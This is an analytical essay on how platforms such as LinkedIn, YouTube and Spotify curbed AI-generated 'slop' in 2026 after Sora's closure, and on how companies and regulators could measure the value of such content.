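OpenAI announced the closure of Sora on 24 March 2026. A spokesperson cited the company's narrower focus and growing demand for computing power (Engadget, *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Sam Altman gave the same reasons in a podcast interview, saying that OpenAI had to concentrate its computing and product capacity on its next generation of models and that "It's always about compute" (TheWrap, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*).

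Reports of events inside the company mostly fit this account. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that OpenAI had already moved Sora's processing power to a new model for coding and business products. Sora's team had proposed a new video model for ChatGPT, but the company decided training it would cost too much. The Decoder, summarising the Journal, also cites copyright problems and staff concerns that low-quality videos made for engagement would damage OpenAI's brand.

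Çelebi (2026), in *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*, draws a different explanation from the same interview, writing that Altman closed Sora to avoid adding the addictive features that would have made it profitable. Çelebi doesn't quote him saying so, and TheWrap's account doesn't mention it. Çelebi also attributes to Altman the user and cost figures that other outlets credit to the Journal. Still, this explanation is compatible with the computing explanation. An app that kept people scrolling past existing clips and ads would have been cheaper to run and easier to make money from, and OpenAI had said from the start that it didn't want to build one.

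Altman's six-month test can hardly have decided Sora's closure, because the app launched on 30 September 2025 and nobody had used it for six months when OpenAI announced the decision. The company may have had early results from its promised wellbeing checks, but it does not appear to have published any. Weak engagement mattered more, probably because it made an expensive product harder to justify. A video feed that costs little to run could have survived losing half its users, which is one reason to be careful about using Sora to predict what will happen to Vibes.

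### The clean-ups of 2026

LinkedIn began limiting the reach of AI slop in the spring. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* explains that the company leaves such posts up but often shows them only to the author's direct contacts. Laura Lorenzetti, a vice president of product, gave the example of long videos of construction accidents paired with generic advice about workplace safety. Many of these videos had already done well on Instagram, so LinkedIn was demoting content with a good engagement record. Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore* lists other targets, including recycled "thought leadership" and stock phrases typical of chatbots.

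At the end of July, LinkedIn added a button labelled "seems like AI slop". According to Fortune (2026), its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said that LinkedIn was also blocking hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day. Within two weeks, more than a million people had used the button, and according to a later article in Fortune (2026), what LinkedIn classed as slop was getting 40% fewer views from members than a few weeks earlier.

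The 40% fall can't all be due to the button, because LinkedIn changed its detection software at about the same time, as TechSpot points out. If the new software defines slop differently, part of the change in the count comes from the definition rather than the feed. To separate the two effects, LinkedIn would have to run the same version of the software on a sample of posts from before and after.

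LinkedIn said it correctly tagged generic content 94% of the time in early tests. The Decoder objects that LinkedIn hasn't said how often it wrongly flags legitimate posts. That rate matters a good deal when most posts are legitimate. Suppose the software catches 94% of generic posts and wrongly flags 6% of the others. If 300 of every 1,000 posts are generic, it will flag 282 of them and 42 legitimate posts, so 13% of its flags will be mistakes. If only 100 are generic, it will flag 94 of them and 54 legitimate posts, so 36% of its flags will be mistakes.

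In YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026), chief executive Neal Mohan named "managing AI slop" as one of the company's priorities for the year. He planned to extend the systems YouTube already used against spam, clickbait and repetitive videos. He also promised new AI tools for creators and reported that more than a million channels a day had used the existing ones in December. LinkedIn, by contrast, removed a feature that offered to improve members' posts with AI.

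In July, YouTube set out three kinds of video that it won't pay for: generic or repetitive content, "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, and AI personas discussing sensitive subjects such as health or finance. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) presents this as a stricter policy, but Tubefilter (2026) says that YouTube only clarified existing rules. When YouTube renamed its policy on "repetitious content" in July 2025, it likewise said that such videos had never qualified for payment. Clearer wording may still change what creators make, and YouTube may enforce an old rule more often.

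Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that YouTube terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them, an average of almost 300 million each. If YouTube had judged by views alone, it would have kept these channels. Creators who make their own videos but never show their faces complained that the crackdown was hurting them too.

Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report a larger number in their Google research on coordinated spam, *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*. They say their system removed 130,000 channels in six months from a platform they identify only as a major video service. Many reports assume the platform is YouTube, but Google has not confirmed this, according to Outlook Respawn.

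Liu and colleagues also say that automation saved about 83 hours of human review, half of what was needed. If those hours cover the same six months, the remaining 83 hours would have allowed about two seconds for each terminated channel, so people can't have looked closely at most of them. The paper's abstract doesn't include a rate of wrongful terminations.

Spotify's best-known figure, 75 million tracks removed, comes from an earlier clean-up. The figure, published in September 2025, covers the previous twelve months and includes bulk uploads, duplicates and other spam as well as AI-generated music. Snapchat has gone further than any of these companies in one respect. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, reports that Snapchat will no longer recommend wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its short-video feed, regardless of their quality.

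People whose own work these filters wrongly catch often have little recourse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' published rules, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when their work was mislabelled as AI-generated. A platform could have a separate appeals process for lost reach or income, but creators may not know that a filter has reduced a post's audience. LinkedIn plans to notify authors whose posts attract many slop reports, which should help.

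### What prompted the clean-ups?

Complaints are the best-documented cause of correction. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said viewers had told the company they found emotionally manipulative videos, such as staged animal rescues, off-putting. YouTube won't pay for these videos, whether or not AI made them. Srinivasan also talked about the quality of members' experience and said LinkedIn wanted to remain a place for "real people and real perspectives".

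Halprin also justified the policy by saying that viewers of such videos "don't want to come back to that channel, or maybe even the platform." If so, YouTube's own retention data might eventually have led it to the same policy, which would help the case for engagement metrics. He gave no figures, so we don't know whether YouTube had measured a loss of viewers or was trying to prevent one. LinkedIn hasn't published evidence of a drop in use either.

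The case for advertiser pressure is weaker. TechRepublic says YouTube's update reflects an effort to protect advertisers' confidence. That is plausible, since YouTube sells ads beside the videos, but it is the outlet's interpretation, and the article doesn't quote YouTube saying so. The money platforms pay uploaders is probably a more direct motive. Kapwing, cited by 凤凰网, estimated that one popular slop channel was earning up to $4.25 million a year before YouTube cut it off. Spotify said it removed spam tracks partly because they take royalties from other musicians.

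Platforms can curb AI content while engagement is still high, but they have mostly done so after the content had become a public embarrassment. The clean-ups also leave engagement as the signal for deploying more of it. Videos that avoid the banned patterns still compete for watch time, and their makers can use the published rules to work out what the filters miss.

### What user controls change

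Users can write instructions on Instagram's "Your Algo" page and in Facebook's version, "Shape Your Feed". Pinterest lets users limit AI-generated posts, and TikTok has been testing a setting in the United States that adjusts how much AI-generated content appears. There are no well-publicised figures for how many people use any of these controls.

About a million people used LinkedIn's button in its first two weeks, or roughly one in a thousand of the site's more than a billion members. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues reviewed the public evidence on such tools in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), after a day-long workshop with people from industry and universities. They found that few people generally use controls over ranking, but the choices of those who do agree well with measures of quality and with survey answers about individual posts.

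A control that few people use can still improve everyone's feed if the platform learns from it. LinkedIn says it uses reports of AI slop as one signal among many and has safeguards to stop groups from targeting an author they dislike. ContentGrip's *LinkedIn says 1M users flagged “AI slop” posts in two weeks* notes that the report button's main purpose is to change the feed of the person who presses it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does this well.

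The best outside test of such buttons found modest effects. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, published *Does This Button Work?*, an experiment with more than 22,000 volunteers on YouTube. Some volunteers' rejections were sent to YouTube, while a comparison group's were not. Pressing "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. YouTube may have improved its controls since then, and the test predates the rapid growth of AI-generated video. Blocking a channel is also less useful when its owner can quickly open another.

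A "less AI" setting also can't remove AI-generated content that the platform doesn't recognise. Suppose 30 of every 100 clips in a feed are AI-generated and the platform recognises 18 of them. A user who asks for no AI content will still get 12 AI-generated clips, or nearly 15% of the remaining 82. Those 12 may also be harder to spot than the 18 that were removed.

Meta judges its Facebook control by retention, which could mean that people kept using Facebook or that they kept using the tool. Neither would show that their instructions changed what they saw, and people who choose to adjust a feed might have come back anyway. Meta could test whether the tool affects retention by giving it to a random half of the people who ask for it and comparing the two groups. Better still, it could count the AI-generated clips in the feeds of users who have asked for fewer, before and after the request.

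### Surveys and quality ratings

Platforms can collect evidence that doesn't depend on what users do in the moment. The usual method starts with a question about a single post, such as whether it was worth the user's time. The company asks this of a small random sample, trains a model to predict the answers for posts that nobody rated, and adds the prediction to the ranking score:

score = predicted seconds watched + c × predicted chance of "worth my time"

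Suppose a user would watch a cat clip for 12 seconds, with a 30% chance of calling that time worthwhile in a survey, and look at a friend's photo for 4 seconds, with a 70% chance. If each post's score is its viewing time in seconds plus c times that chance, the photo ranks first only when c is above 20. With a lower c, the clip ranks first, just as it would without the survey.

Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back, and that adding survey answers and measures of quality can raise retention further. This weakens the idea that a company has to choose between its users' opinions and its growth. But a company that adopts surveys to raise retention will tend to stop increasing c once retention stops rising, even if users would be happier with a larger c.

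Quality ratings work similarly, except that trained raters judge posts against written criteria. If three raters each spend two minutes per clip, rating 10,000 clips takes 1,000 hours and costs $25,000 at an assumed $25 an hour. A model can then predict how they would rate the whole feed. Raters can catch errors that a satisfied viewer misses, such as the wrong number of cookies in a counting video.

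Choosing the criteria is the hard part. Mohan wrote that YouTube had learned not to impose preconceived ideas on creators, and noted that videos of people playing games once seemed odd and are now mainstream. A panel of raters in 2008 might well have marked them down. Ratings for factual accuracy are easier to defend than ratings for taste, and a company could rate accuracy alone. YouTube is also testing viewer surveys to identify slop, according to Constantin. These surveys leave more of the judgment to the audience.

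### Long-running holdout groups

An ordinary A/B test lasts a few weeks. A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of users who go without a change for much longer, often a year, while everyone else gets it. To test a supply of AI-generated clips, a company would:

1. Keep the clips out of the feeds of, say, 1% of users.
2. Leave that group alone for a year, even if early results favour the clips.
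3. Compare how often the two groups come back, what they complain about and how they answer the same survey questions.

In 2022, Facebook's analytics team reported that when the company sent people fewer notifications, they used the app less at first. The loss shrank over the following months and eventually became a gain, and people were also more satisfied. A short test would have shown only the loss. Although videos differ from notifications, both can attract attention at first but wear out people's patience over time.

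The main difficulty with surveying users is getting enough answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes can alter how often people report specific experiences, such as harassment, but seldom change satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. By the usual rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting a one-point change in the share of users who are satisfied takes about 40,000 answers per group. If 2% of people answer, the company has to ask two million people in each group. That is easy for Instagram, where 1% of daily users is 20 million people. Detecting a three-point change takes only about 4,400 answers per group, which even a fairly small app could collect.

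OpenAI had a good opportunity to run a version of this test with Sora. The app was invitation-only at first, so OpenAI could have given out some invitations by lottery and, six months later, asked both the winners and the losers how their lives were going. Altman's question required users to imagine life without Sora, but the losers could have described it from experience.

If human creators quit, a platform can't detect the loss with a holdout group of viewers, because the creators' videos disappear from that group's feeds as well as everyone else's. Detecting it would require comparing whole countries or subject areas.

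### Netflix's estimate of what an item adds

Removing content to measure its value is slow and sometimes annoys people, so Netflix has developed a way to estimate the result from data it already has. An item's clicks depend on where the recommender puts it as well as on how good it is. The method, described in *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), therefore estimates how much engagement the service would lose if the item were gone and the recommender showed its next-best choice instead.

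Suppose 12% of the people who see an AI-generated clip click on it, and 11% would have clicked on the clip shown in its place. A raw count for the AI-generated clip would be 120 clicks per 1,000 views, but that is only 10 more than the other clip would have received.

The estimate takes four steps:

1. The recommender sometimes picks an item partly at random and records the probability of that pick.
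2. It logs how the user responds.
3. The analysts give more weight to responses that followed unlikely picks. An item with a 10% chance of appearing counts ten times as much as one that was certain to appear, which corrects for the recommender's habit of favouring some items.
4. They use the weighted responses to estimate engagement under two policies, the normal one and one without the item. The difference is what the item adds.

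For a whole homepage, where several models choose in turn, Guo and colleagues split the answer in two:

contribution = irreplaceability × universality

Irreplaceability is how much an item adds when it is eligible to appear, and universality is how often it is eligible. For example, a documentary that adds 5 clicks per 100 visits when eligible, but is eligible for only 2% of visits, contributes 0.1 clicks per 100 visits overall. A sitcom that adds 0.2 and is eligible for 80% contributes 0.16. The sitcom has the higher total, but the documentary's few potential viewers would miss it much more. This kind of evidence would show whether the forty families really wanted a cartoon about an excavator driver.

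Netflix checked the method against 11 A/B tests that had removed rows of titles from its homepage. The estimates matched the measured losses closely, with an R² of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect fit). Once the random picks are in place, each new estimate requires little more than computing time, but every random pick risks showing someone a worse title. All four researchers worked at Netflix, and they tested rows of curated titles, not AI-generated clips.

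To apply the method to AI slop, a company deciding how much AI-generated video to supply should estimate the effect of removing the whole category, or half of it, rather than individual clips. If a feed contains a thousand nearly identical cat soap operas and one is removed, another takes its place. Each clip's contribution is therefore close to zero, even if viewers would be sorry to lose the whole genre.

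The method's results also depend on the measure the company chooses. Guo and colleagues use clicks or retention, so an item that people click on and regret still looks valuable. The mathematics would also work with survey answers in place of clicks, so the company could estimate how many worthwhile minutes an AI-generated clip adds compared with the next-best choice. It would need far more answers than a typical survey collects, because the weighting in the third step makes the estimates noisy.

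### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating the decision to deploy more AI-generated content. Its strictest duties, which first took effect in August 2023, cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn. Every year, these platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to children, public debate and mental wellbeing, and consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. They must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Act requires them to take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and submit to an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

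The Act doesn't forbid ranking by engagement. A platform can still show more AI-generated video because people watch it, provided it has assessed the risks and can defend its response to them. It must also offer at least one version of its recommendations that isn't based on profiling the user, but that version may contain just as many AI-generated clips. In February 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing features such as infinite scroll and its highly personalised recommender. That case concerns how the feed holds users' attention, regardless of whether AI made the videos.

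The Act's reach depends on a platform's size, and a new AI video app can grow for some time before it has 45 million users in the EU. AppGoblin estimates that the separate Vibes app for Android has far fewer than that worldwide. When people post clips from Vibes to Instagram, however, Instagram's duties cover what its own recommender does with them.

The EU's AI Act requires disclosure but doesn't limit how much AI-generated content a platform shows. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide generators have had to mark their output in a form that software can detect, with a grace period until 2 December for generators already on the market. Professional users of AI must also disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic content that falsely appears authentic. This duty doesn't apply to a hobbyist who posts a cartoon. Reliable marks would make "less AI" settings work better. They could also reduce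 engagement with labelled clips, as the TikTok comparison found, and so lower the clips' rank without any further rule.

Since March 2022, Chinese law has barred recommendation services from using algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. This directly restricts what companies can optimise for, though its effect depends on how officials define addiction. Since September 2025, Chinese law has also required labels on AI-generated content.

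In the United States, lawsuits have put more pressure on feed design than any general federal law on ranking. Çelebi mentions a 2026 case in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harmful features and awarded $6 million in damages. Meta earns that much from advertising in about 15 minutes, but many similar verdicts could make an engaging feature unprofitable.

European law may also help outsiders check the companies' claims. Since late October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, if they need it to study systemic risks. They could ask what share of posts and views is AI-generated, or how users in a long-running holdout group differed from everyone else. But platforms can object on grounds such as trade secrets, and researchers can't get test results if the company never ran the test.
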